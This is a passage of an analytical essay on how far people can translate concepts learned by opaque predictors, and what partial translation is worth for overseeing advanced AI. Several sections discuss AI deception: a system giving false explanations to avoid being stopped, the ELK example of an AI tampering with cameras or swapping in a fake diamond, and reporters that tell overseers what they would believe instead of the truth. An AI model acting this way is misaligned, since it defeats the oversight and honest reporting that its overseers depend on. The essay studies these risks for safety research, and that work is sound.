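Most of these projects end by naming a feature, which rules out concepts that have no words. *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* (Ng, Masarone and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with programs that sort patients into groups. Different programs produce different groups from the same data, and researchers can choose between them by checking which groups match known clinical features. Ng and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias. The check would discard a grouping that matched nothing known, even if it were the real discovery.

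The absence of new concepts from the table is therefore weaker evidence that they are rare than it seems. A team that demonstrated a new concept could easily publish it, but the usual procedure would record one as a failed translation, and failed translations are seldom published. The chess study is the only one in the table that tried to teach people a feature without describing it, and the only one with a plausible candidate for a new concept.

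### Data leakage and predictors with nothing to explain

Some predictors perform well only because of mistakes in testing, known generally as *data leakage*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious link between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Their definition covers the pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital, as well as simpler errors, such as using blood-pressure drugs to predict who has high blood pressure, or putting images of the same patient in both the training and the test set.

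Suppose a network has learned nothing about a disease, but 30% of its test images are copies of training images, which it has memorised. It gives copies of sick patients' images a score of 1, copies of healthy patients' images 0, and every other image 0.5. It correctly ranks a pair of one sick and one healthy patient whenever at least one of the two images is a copy. Neither is a copy in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, and these are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755.

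Leakage can give a network that detects nothing about a disease a higher AUC than those of the mug-shot network and the tumour-survival model. Researchers trying to explain the network would find that no feature of the disease recovered any of its performance, and might conclude that it had found something beyond human concepts. Leakage can also inflate the unexplained performance of a model that does detect something. If a model's true AUC is 0.70 and leakage raises the measured AUC to 0.90, features that capture all of the real signal appear to recover only half of the model's performance above chance.

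Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews reporting leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. The affected share ranged from 18 of 122 papers in a brain imaging review to all 17 in a satellite imaging review. These reviews aren't a consistent sample, so they can't be used to calculate an overall rate. Most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they would have missed some errors.

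Kapoor and Narayanan also checked the research on predicting civil war, where they found 12 papers that had a separate test set and had shared all their code and data. Four had leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older method. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. Anyone who had tried to explain the advantage by what the complex models had learned about war would have been wrong, because it came almost entirely from the errors.

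### A worked example

Suppose researchers build 100 opaque predictors and study every one. The numbers and the chances of publication here are invented.

| Outcome | True number | Chance of publication | Number published | Share of the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 40 | 0.3 | 12 | 33% |
| Recombination | 35 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 49% |
| New concept | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Never translated | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 6% |
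| All | 100 | | 36 | 100% |

Publication reduces the share of untranslated cases from a fifth to an eighteenth and raises the share of new concepts from a twentieth to an eighth. Excluding artifacts, people translated 40 of 60 predictors overall (67%), but 22 of the 24 in the literature (92%).

The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate how many cases there were before publication. The hand-picked table has 11 recombinations and three untranslated cases, so people translated 79% of the predictors that weren't artifacts or in dispute. Dividing each count by its invented chance of publication, 0.5 for recombinations and 0.1 for untranslated cases, gives 22 recombinations and 30 untranslated cases, which lowers the success rate to 42%. If untranslated cases had a 0.3 chance of publication instead, the rate would be 69%, so the answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody has measured.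 The correction may also go too far, because the table was assembled partly to show failures.

### Reviews that count everything

A few sources start from a whole body of work instead of its best-known results. In the most thorough, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for every paper from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning on chest X-rays or CT scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant and 319 remained after a full reading. Only 61 passed a quality check, since many didn't explain basics such as how the team had chosen its final model.

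None of the 61 models was fit for clinical use, and 54 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. In 47 papers, the researchers had tested the model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen teams reported a test on outside data, but one hadn't noticed that its outside dataset contained its training images. Of the 62 papers in the review's later, published version, Princeton University lists 16 as having leakage.

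Roberts and colleagues also tried to judge whether the inputs behind each prediction were biased. They couldn't do so for 38 of the 61 papers that passed the quality check (about 62%), because a network had learned the features and nobody knew what they were. The models in those 38 papers were opaque predictors with no recorded outcome. DeGrave's results suggest that many of them relied on artifacts, but a poor study design doesn't prove that any particular model did.

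Retinal scans are the other useful source. *Optical coherence tomography* uses light to produce cross-sections of the retina, and researchers have trained programs on these scans without specifying what to look for. In one common approach, a program learns what healthy scans look like and flags whatever differs. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. It lists nine established signs of disease that the programs found, such as fluid in the retina and fatty deposits beneath it, and describes only two unfamiliar candidates.

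This is useful evidence because the search didn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, and it still returned mostly known signs. However, Wittmann and colleagues find that the programs work best on things with strong contrast and sharp edges, which are also the easiest for doctors to notice. Their count isn't complete, because they chose the studies they considered most relevant. Three of them had also helped develop some of the methods.

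One of the two candidates comes from Waldstein, Seeböck and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning*. They trained a network on 54,900 scans of 1,094 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The network compressed each narrow column of a scan into 20 numbers, then compressed those columns into 20 numbers for the whole scan. Of the column features they examined closely, one tracked fluid and another probably tracked bright deposits under the retina. Specialists couldn't match a third feature to any reported sign. It followed the large blood vessels behind the retina, with gaps in the centre in patients who saw less well. If it holds up, it will be a recombination, because its description uses only familiar terms.

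The 20 whole-scan features have no location in the image, so nobody could compare them with anatomy. Together they explained 29% of the variation in how sharply patients saw, against 20% for 21 conventional measurements. The study's abstract instead gives the larger gap for vision in dim light, 46% against 29%, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.1). When Wittmann and colleagues reviewed the study six years later, they described the gaps in the vessel pattern but didn't mention that nobody could interpret the whole-scan features.

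### What a fair census would need

A fair count would require registering predictors before anyone tried to explain them. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose something similar for prediction. Researchers would file one plan before training a model, stating the question, the data, the measure of success and the rival methods, and a second plan before testing it. Readers could then compare the plans with the paper and notice missing results. When machine-learning researchers tried a template for these plans on an example problem, several might have reported biased performance estimates without it.

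A census of explanations would need a further plan, filed after the model's performance was known but before anyone looked inside it. It would fix the list of known concepts to compare against, the data for measuring the recovered share, and how much time the team would spend before giving up. Someone would first have to check for leakage, perhaps with Kapoor and Narayanan's 21 questions, and test the model on outside data. Some participants should learn the feature from examples, without a description, so that the census could also detect new concepts. Every registered predictor would then need a published outcome, even if the team had given up on explaining it. Delavari's team did this on a small scale when it reported all 14 of its hypotheses about the retina, most of which failed.

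The census would also have to be large. If 5% of predictors relied on new concepts, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 36% of the time, and getting that chance below 5% would take a sample of about 60. Sixty projects like the mug-shot study would be expensive.

Language models could reduce the work of naming, but they learn from the same filtered literature. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems learn too little about how ideas fail when the published record contains too few failed experiments, and it cites evidence that systems for summarising papers can leave out negative findings. People would therefore have to check the failures in the register themselves.

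## Whether narrow predictors are a fair comparison for superhuman AI

Even a complete census would count only predictors that each do one narrow job. Anyone who uses its results to forecast how well people will understand a superhuman AI is treating these predictors as a *reference class*, a set of past cases of the same kind as the one being forecast.

To estimate the chance that a 50-year-old smoker who flies small planes will die within a year, an insurer could look up the death rate of 50-year-olds, of smokers or of amateur pilots. The customer belongs to all three groups, and their death rates differ. The group of 50-year-old smokers who fly small planes matches best, but it may be so small that its death rate mostly reflects chance. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the *reference-class problem*. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised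 using the narrowest group that has reliable statistics.

The best-matching reference class for superhuman AI would be systems that outperform people at nearly everything, but nobody has such a system to study. Wider classes include scientific predictors, game-playing programs, language models and computer-generated proofs. Of these, only scientific predictors have a record of any length.

### Why the record is relevant at all

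The small networks in the record learn in much the same way as today's largest AI systems, so both can develop features that people have no words for. Some of the small networks also do things that experts can't. No other kind of AI system has a comparable record of translations that researchers have checked.

The record is direct evidence about one proposal for using advanced AI, called "microscope AI". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports that Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, thought people could train a model to predict, never let it act, and inspect its insides to find out what it had learned about the world. The retinal and tumour networks are small examples of this. But Olah thought *agents*, systems that take actions themselves, would probably outcompete microscope AI, and most worries about superhuman AI concern agents.

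Beating experts also means something different for narrow predictors than for a superhuman AI. Ophthalmologists couldn't tell a man's retina from a woman's because they had never had a reason to try, and a short training raised them above chance. A superhuman AI would also beat people at skills they have practised all their lives, where they have already made most of the easy discoveries. The record of narrow predictors probably makes translation look easier than it would be for those skills. The closest case in that record is AlphaZero's chess, where the evidence comes from four players.

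### Which way the differences push

A narrow predictor has one task, usually one type of data, and one label. That makes it easier to translate than a general system, partly because researchers can test their explanations against the label. If they think the retinal network responds to redness around the optic disc, they can measure that redness in new photographs and check whether it predicts sex. They have no such label for a concept that a general system uses for many purposes.

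A general system also has many more concepts that matter at once. Suppose people can translate 80% of them, and a plan depends on ten. If the chances of translating each concept are independent, people will translate all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A success rate that seems high for single predictors could therefore leave most complicated plans partly unexplained.

On the other hand, a system that starts from human concepts should be easier to translate than one that starts from pixels or DNA. Language models learn first from text that people wrote, which is full of human concepts, while the retinal network learned from pixels and was given no ophthalmology text. It is unclear how much of this advantage remains, because developers also train language models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and AlphaZero became superhuman by trial and error alone.

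Language should also help, because people can ask a language model to describe what it has learned, which they cannot do with a tumour network. Gemma's English descriptions of new words worked nearly as well as the words themselves. Being able to ask is a large advantage if the answers are accurate, but fluency is weak evidence of accuracy.

Planning makes translation harder. A predictor's output depends only on the current case, but a planner chooses an action for its predicted effects many steps later, so anyone who wants to understand the action has to know those predictions. AlphaZero's odd bishop move made sense only in light of a queen sacrifice much later in the game.

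A general system may also have reasons to mislead. The X-ray networks that recognised the hospital fooled their makers unintentionally, and simple tests exposed them. A system that pursues goals of its own might give a false explanation because the true one would lead people to stop it. Hubinger limits Olah's hopes for catching problems by inspection to cases where the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Deception would make translation harder and failures harder to notice, so people might count a false translation as a success.

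Most of these differences suggest that the record makes translating superhuman AI concepts look easier than it would be, but nobody has measured any of them, and the advantage of learning from human text could be large. The difference in strength could point either way, because researchers disagree about whether stronger systems are harder to understand.

### Olah's curve

*Legibility* is how well people can state and use the concepts a system relies on. Olah conjectured that it rises and falls as models get stronger. In Hubinger's account, the simplest models are easy to understand, since a linear regression is just a list of weights. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014,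 which was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until about human level, after which models would use "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

If the curve is right, the predictors in the record fall on a different part of it from superhuman AI. Many of them are small networks trained on limited data, so some of their untranslated features may be confused ones that a stronger network would replace with something cleaner. The planetary-orbit network, which learned a patchwork of local rules, looks like an example. A superhuman system could have fewer confused features but more alien concepts, and we couldn't tell from the record whether its concepts would be easier or harder to translate overall.

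Hubinger thinks the curve shows legibility falling past human level only because it assumes an unaided human reader, and that someone helped by other AI systems might keep up. This is plausible for reading through a huge number of features. Olah thought a full translation of a network might be as long as the source code of Linux, which has millions of lines. Help from AI is less obviously enough for a concept that no person can grasp, since an assistant that understands it still has to explain it to a person.

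Later evidence gives little support to the rest of the curve. In *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, says that the smallest language models are easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah saw in image networks. Olah replied that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to show a vague intuition based on informal observations. He had noticed that a network that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand with no intermediate layer and very hard to understand with one, and that larger image networks then seemed to get gradually clearer.

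Olah also listed other explanations for this pattern. Weaker networks may have memorised more of their training images, which seems to make features messier. They may also have more superposition, so that clear features look confused because they share neurons. Or the pattern may be peculiar to images. He suspected a combination, and thought superposition was the main problem in language models. If superposition is the main cause, better sparse autoencoders could make the middle of the curve legible without changing the models.

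A more systematic test also went against the curve. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested units from nine vision networks by asking people to predict, from example images, which new images would activate a given unit. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, although they were much better at recognising images. This removes the main reason to expect that concepts keep getting clearer up to human level. It doesn't show that stronger models have alien concepts, because the test used single units, where superposition is a problem.

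### Human chess concepts in early and late layers

People sometimes cite the chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied as evidence for the alien end of the curve. Google DeepMind built the model, which has 270 million parameters in 18 layers. It chooses moves without searching ahead and has a rating of about 2750, which few human grandmasters reach. The researchers looked for six human concepts in it, including the knight outpost, a square where a knight is hard to drive away.

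They took positions from a collection that experts had sorted by theme. For each concept, they looked for a vector that scores positions with the concept above positions without it, as Schut's team had done with AlphaZero's better and worse lines of play. They also tried logistic regression and a small neural network. Accuracy was highest in layers 2 to 5 and typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15, so some probes of the late layers did no better than guessing, which would be right about half the time.

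To test whether the network had grasped the concepts or memorised standard positions, the researchers used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on both kinds. These are the results for the vectors:

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
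|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%, but their published figures show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three methods. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The drop could instead come from the probes. A probe trained on ordinary positions may detect features that usually accompany an outpost, then fail when those features are missing, even if the network represents outposts well.

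The drop between layers is larger, but it compares parts of one network. Late layers in any chess network, weak or strong, have to produce a choice of move, so they may discard information about the position that the choice no longer needs. The drop therefore can't show that chess networks become less human-like as they get stronger. Researchers would have to run the same probes on several networks of different strengths to show that.

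The three methods agreed about the drop, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one probe. But the most flexible method, the small neural network, was the least accurate even on ordinary chess, at 57–67%. It should have been the best at finding concepts represented in complicated ways, so it probably had too few positions to learn from. The study is good evidence that simple probes get worse at detecting human concepts in the late layers, but weak evidence that the chess network has replaced those concepts with alien ones.

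### Whether capable systems converge on the same concepts

Some alignment researchers expect strong systems to use mostly familiar concepts. The best-known version of this view is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which John Wentworth developed in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Almost none of the detail about the position and speed of each molecule in a box of gas affects anything far from the box, so someone predicting how the gas will affect the rest of the room needs little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth conjectures that most of the world can be summarized this way, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at the same ones because the world is the same for all of them.

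If he is right, superhuman AI would have its own concept of a tree or a diamond, and it would be close to ours. People would still have to find it inside the system, but they wouldn't have to learn a new concept. The tumour study is a small example, since a network and a group of pathologists independently found nearly the same feature.

The orbit network is evidence against the hypothesis, at least for limited training, because it predicted orbits well without force, which is among the most natural summaries in physics. The hypothesis also may not extend to systems much stronger than people, because which details count as irrelevant depends on what someone can measure and control. A system that could track and steer individual molecules would have uses for more than temperature and pressure. People's concepts might then be good summaries at our scale, but a superhuman system might use them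 only when dealing with us.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that large networks come to resemble each other. It measures how much a picture's or caption's nearest neighbours in one network overlap with its nearest neighbours in another. Image networks that did well on more tasks resembled each other more. Larger language models also resembled image networks more than smaller ones did, although the language models had been trained on text and the image networks on pictures.

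The overlap between language and image networks reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two kinds of network shared one or two out of ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Even if networks converge with each other, they may not converge with people. They could settle on the same alien concept, or all learn it from the same internet data. Lomasov and colleagues cite Shani and colleagues (2025), who found that language models compress information differently from people even where their outputs look alike.

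Huh and colleagues argue that representations converge because few ways of representing the world are good for many tasks at once, so a system that has to do more tasks has fewer options. A network with one narrow task is less constrained and can get by with a shortcut. If they are right, narrow predictors should rely on odd features more often than general systems do, and their record would make us too pessimistic about general systems in this respect.

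### A proof that people can check but not yet follow

Mathematics, one of the fields people have practised longest, has an example from a general system. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a smooth estimate, and the conjecture implies that this deviation is as small as possible. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

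Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran four separate checks on the proof, and it had passed them all by the next day. Mathematicians have been slower to understand it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the argument that Alpöge sketched in an accompanying note made no sense to experts, who took the claim seriously only because of the Lean code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying "we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

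Much of the length turned out to be unnecessary. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real figure at 60,000. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. They also posted a longer version for readers, with about 300,000 lines. The shortest proof a computer will accept is evidently not the easiest for a person to read. Similarly, a small network isn't automatically easy to understand, though shrinking the network did help in Cowley's models of V4 neurons.

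People have understood the proof's outline faster than its core. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and three stages. The first stage sets an upper bound on a weighted sum over the primes, taken over intervals that can start arbitrarily far out. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would affect this sum in a way the bound rules out. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to exclude zeros to the left. The guide describes the last two stages as well understood and the first as the hard one. The first stage's tools include chains of about √x "theta lifts", where x is the length of the sum. These operations carry functions from one highly symmetric setting to another.

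Others have got stuck on the ceiling too. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from the ceiling, then reduces the ceiling to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. The short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) does not derive the arithmetic bound either. People have translated the frame of the proof, but not the ceiling.

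All of this happened within two weeks, so it is much too early to call the ceiling untranslatable. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results of that month by how well mathematicians had "digested" them and put this one last. He noted that a human author was at least available to help.

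Mathematicians disagree about whether it matters that the proof came before the understanding. Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was outrageous of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, replied in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that proof and understanding used to come together but are now separate, and that having the proof lets the work of understanding begin. One of his readers pointed out that no single person understands the whole classification of finite simple groups, a very long proof by many people. Human mathematics can be illegible too, though different people understand different parts of that proof.

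Early evidence suggests that the Riemann proof recombines known ideas. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. He automatically sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof drew on the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. The sorting relied on the names of files and results, so it is only a rough guide. Zador also compares a proof that mathematicians can't follow to a scientific prediction made without understanding.

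An earlier AI proof is an example of a completed translation. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker statement that confines the zeros to a band around the line. Specialists have since unpacked it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected that one would need them. Alexander Dunn, who had helped develop some of the techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", which makes it a recombination by the standards of the record.

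These two proofs make the record look more relevant, since a general system working beyond what experts had managed also produced what look like recombinations. But a Lean proof has to define everything it uses in terms Lean already has. Although it can be too long for people to follow, it can't contain an undefined concept, so proofs are a poor place to find the most worrying kind of alien concept. A proof also doesn't show how the system found it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so the ideas that guided a search may not appear in the result.

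Mathematics is also unusual in that people can trust a result before they understand it, because a small program can check a proof of any length. No such program can check a plan for running a hospital or a power grid, so people would have to understand more of the plan before relying on it.

### How much weight to give the record

A forecaster can use an imperfect reference class by counting each of its cases as a fraction of a case. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that people have tried to translate 20 predictors and failed on 3. Suppose also that before seeing these cases, the forecaster thought every possible share of untranslated cases, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If each past case has weight w, the expected untranslated share is

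(3w + 1) / (20w + 2).

The added 1 and 2 come from the prior, which has the same effect as two extra cases, one translated and one not.

| Weight of each past case | Expected untranslated share | Chance that more than half go untranslated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 22 = 18% | less than 0.1% |
| 1/5 | 1.6 / 6 = 27% | about 10% |
| 0 | 1 / 2 = 50% | 50% |

Cutting the weight to a fifth raises the expected share by only nine percentage points, but it multiplies the chance that most concepts go untranslated by more than a hundred. The second effect matters more to anyone planning for bad outcomes.

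The prior also matters more when the record has less weight. If the forecaster's prior is still worth two cases but they start out expecting 10% of cases to go untranslated, their forecast is 15% with the record at full weight and 13% at one-fifth weight. If they start at 90%, the forecast is 22% at full weight and 40% at one-fifth. People who disagree about alien concepts should therefore reach similar forecasts if they accept the comparison and very different ones if they mostly reject it.

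Giving these cases less weight doesn't correct for publication bias, because it only moves the forecast towards the forecaster's starting belief. If three more failures went unpublished, so that the true count was 6 out of 23, the expected share would be 28% at full weight and 33% at one-fifth weight. The forecaster therefore has to correct for hidden failures before lowering the weight.

Nobody has measured the weight, and one-fifth is only an illustration. Forecasters could estimate it by using the record to predict cases closer to superhuman AI, then checking how accurate the predictions are. The ceiling in the Riemann proof is one possible test case. The record suggests that it has a short explanation in existing terms, and number theorists are already looking for one.

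## What partial translation is worth for overseeing an AI

A translation can be good enough for science but not for oversight. In the tumour study, clusters of cancer cells beside fat recovered 81% of the survival network's above-chance performance. Pathologists can look for those clusters without the network, so the unexplained 19% doesn't make the discovery less useful. But if a hospital let the network decide who gets chemotherapy, that 19% would affect patients, and the hospital would need to know what produced it.

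An overseer also works in the opposite direction from scientists, who start with a feature inside a model and look for words to describe it. The overseer starts with a question in human words, such as whether a plan will hurt anyone, and has to find where the AI's internal model holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* about this problem. In announcing the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

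### Two ways to answer a question about a diamond

In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search program tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people. That sequence might stop a robber, but it might instead replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good.

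To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering in its calculations. Information like this, which shapes the predictions without appearing in them, is the predictor's *latent knowledge*. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works, so the owner needs far less than a full translation of the AI.

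The obvious method, training the reporter on simple cases where people can tell what happened, does not guarantee that it will answer honestly in hard ones, because two very different reporters would do equally well on the simple cases. A *direct translator* works out the answer from the predictor's model of the vault. If that model tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks whether a diamond is at any point in the room. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage to work out what a person watching it would believe.

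The translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training data cannot separate them. If people mislabel a few cases, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. When the camera shows a fake diamond, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

### Why better training data may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game in which one player proposes a method and the other tries to describe a possible AI on which it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method.

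Suppose a person operates the vault, tampers with the camera to fool other people, and then labels the footage truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get some answers wrong. One that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick people know would get them right, but it would still miss a trick based on physics that people don't understand.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but that might take far more computing power than training the vault AI. Christiano and colleagues think a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily take much more computing power to train than a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold. The history of opaque predictors supports this view, since people can still explain only part of what the 2017 retinal network does.

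People might instead adopt the best available model of the world directly, even if they could never have discovered it themselves. That model may have no part that corresponds to a diamond. An AI might track atoms, for instance, while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things a model of the world contains. They worry more about messier mismatches, in which people would not recognise the AI's categories as abstractions at all. In 2021 they could not say whether finding the right correspondence made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

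"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers a complexity penalty for reporters, the models trained to answer questions about what a predictor knows. A reporter that simulates a person's whole picture of the world should need more machinery than one that looks up a single fact in the predictor. But the larger and stranger the predictor's model is, the more machinery it takes to look up even a simple fact, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, and at some point simulating the person becomes simpler. The penalty is therefore least reliable for the AIs whose concepts are furthest from ours.

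All of this assumes that the AI has something like a diamond in its model. *Core assumptions of ELK*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the problem can't be solved without this assumption, because there may be no natural difference between the translator and the simulator. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the assumption will usually hold for everyday objects.

### The missing outside check

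A scientist who misreads a model usually finds out by testing the interpretation. Most of the hypotheses Delavari's team drew from the retinal network failed on new photographs. Walker and Sinz could show a computed image to the living neuron, and a proof checker will reject an invalid proof. In the vault, the obvious check is the camera, which the AI's plan may have altered. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues doubt they would be enough against very sophisticated plans. They also dislike the idea of people continually adding sensors to guard against their own AI.

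Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. They show that truthful and honest answers coincide for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information, which makes rewarding true answers look like a good way to get honest ones.

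Their main theorem shows why this can fail. Suppose the graders, whether people or programs, are always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. Then a training method that goes only by the AI's behaviour, and has no other way of preferring one capable AI to another, may produce an AI that reports what the graders would conclude. If the graders also make mistakes during training, in a pattern the AI can learn, every AI that performs as well as possible will be dishonest in this sense.

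The main theorem shows what may happen but not how likely it is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal activity. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They leave the case where the variables differ, called ontology mismatch, for later work, so the real problem could be harder than the one they analyse.

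Researchers can build an artificial version of the missing check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets and a set of language models trained to make systematic errors. The researchers know the right answers, so they can test whether a model's internal activity reveals them when its output doesn't. This is the closest equivalent to testing a predictor on new patients, but it works only for questions that people can already answer.

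*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get more out of training. It relies on earlier evidence that models often contain the relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. Researchers train the model under a range of oversight, from weak to strong, and tell it which level applies. When they deploy it, they ask for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would want. No such evaluator exists, so the method still depends on the model generalising from cases people can check to cases they can't.

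### Twenty harmful decisions

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 20 are harmful. Researchers have named some of its features, and a simple model that uses only those features reproduces 9,500 of the decisions. The other 500 are the residual. How much this partial translation helps with oversight depends on how many of the 20 harmful decisions are in the residual.

| | Harm is unrelated to the residual | An untranslated feature causes the harm |
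|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions among the 9,500 explained ones | about 19 | 0 |
| Harmful decisions among the 500 unexplained ones | about 1 | 20 |
| Chance of catching at least one by reviewing 50 random decisions | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of catching at least one by reviewing 50 unexplained decisions | 10% | 88% |

The 95% is the same in both columns, so the overseer can't use it to determine which one applies. Even if the named features reproduced 99.8% of the decisions, the remaining 20 could be exactly the harmful ones.

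There is reason to expect something closer to the right-hand column, because developers will usually fix a harmful decision when they can trace it to a feature they understand. The remaining harm will then tend to come from features they don't understand, even if the AI isn't trying to hide anything.

The last row shows that the partial translation helps the overseer choose where to look, which raises the chance of finding a problem from 10% to 88% in the right-hand column. But this assumes that a reviewer who looks closely at a harmful decision will recognise the harm. If the harm resembles the fake diamond, 50 reviews could find nothing in either column.

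### Average success and the worst case

Whether results like the 95% are encouraging depends on the standard. An *average-case* standard measures how well a translation works on typical decisions, as the recovered share does. A *worst-case* standard requires it to work even when failure would do the most damage. Christiano and colleagues apply the worst-case standard to training too. They want a method that works however strangely the AI turns out to think, because they fear that one suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to replace it.

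In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would detect lying, power-seeking and other problems. He says partial progress is useful because every advance makes it easier to diagnose a model. In one exercise, a team secretly gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also reports that researchers had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, they had found about 3% at most. Amodei also expects interpretability to give his company a commercial advantage.

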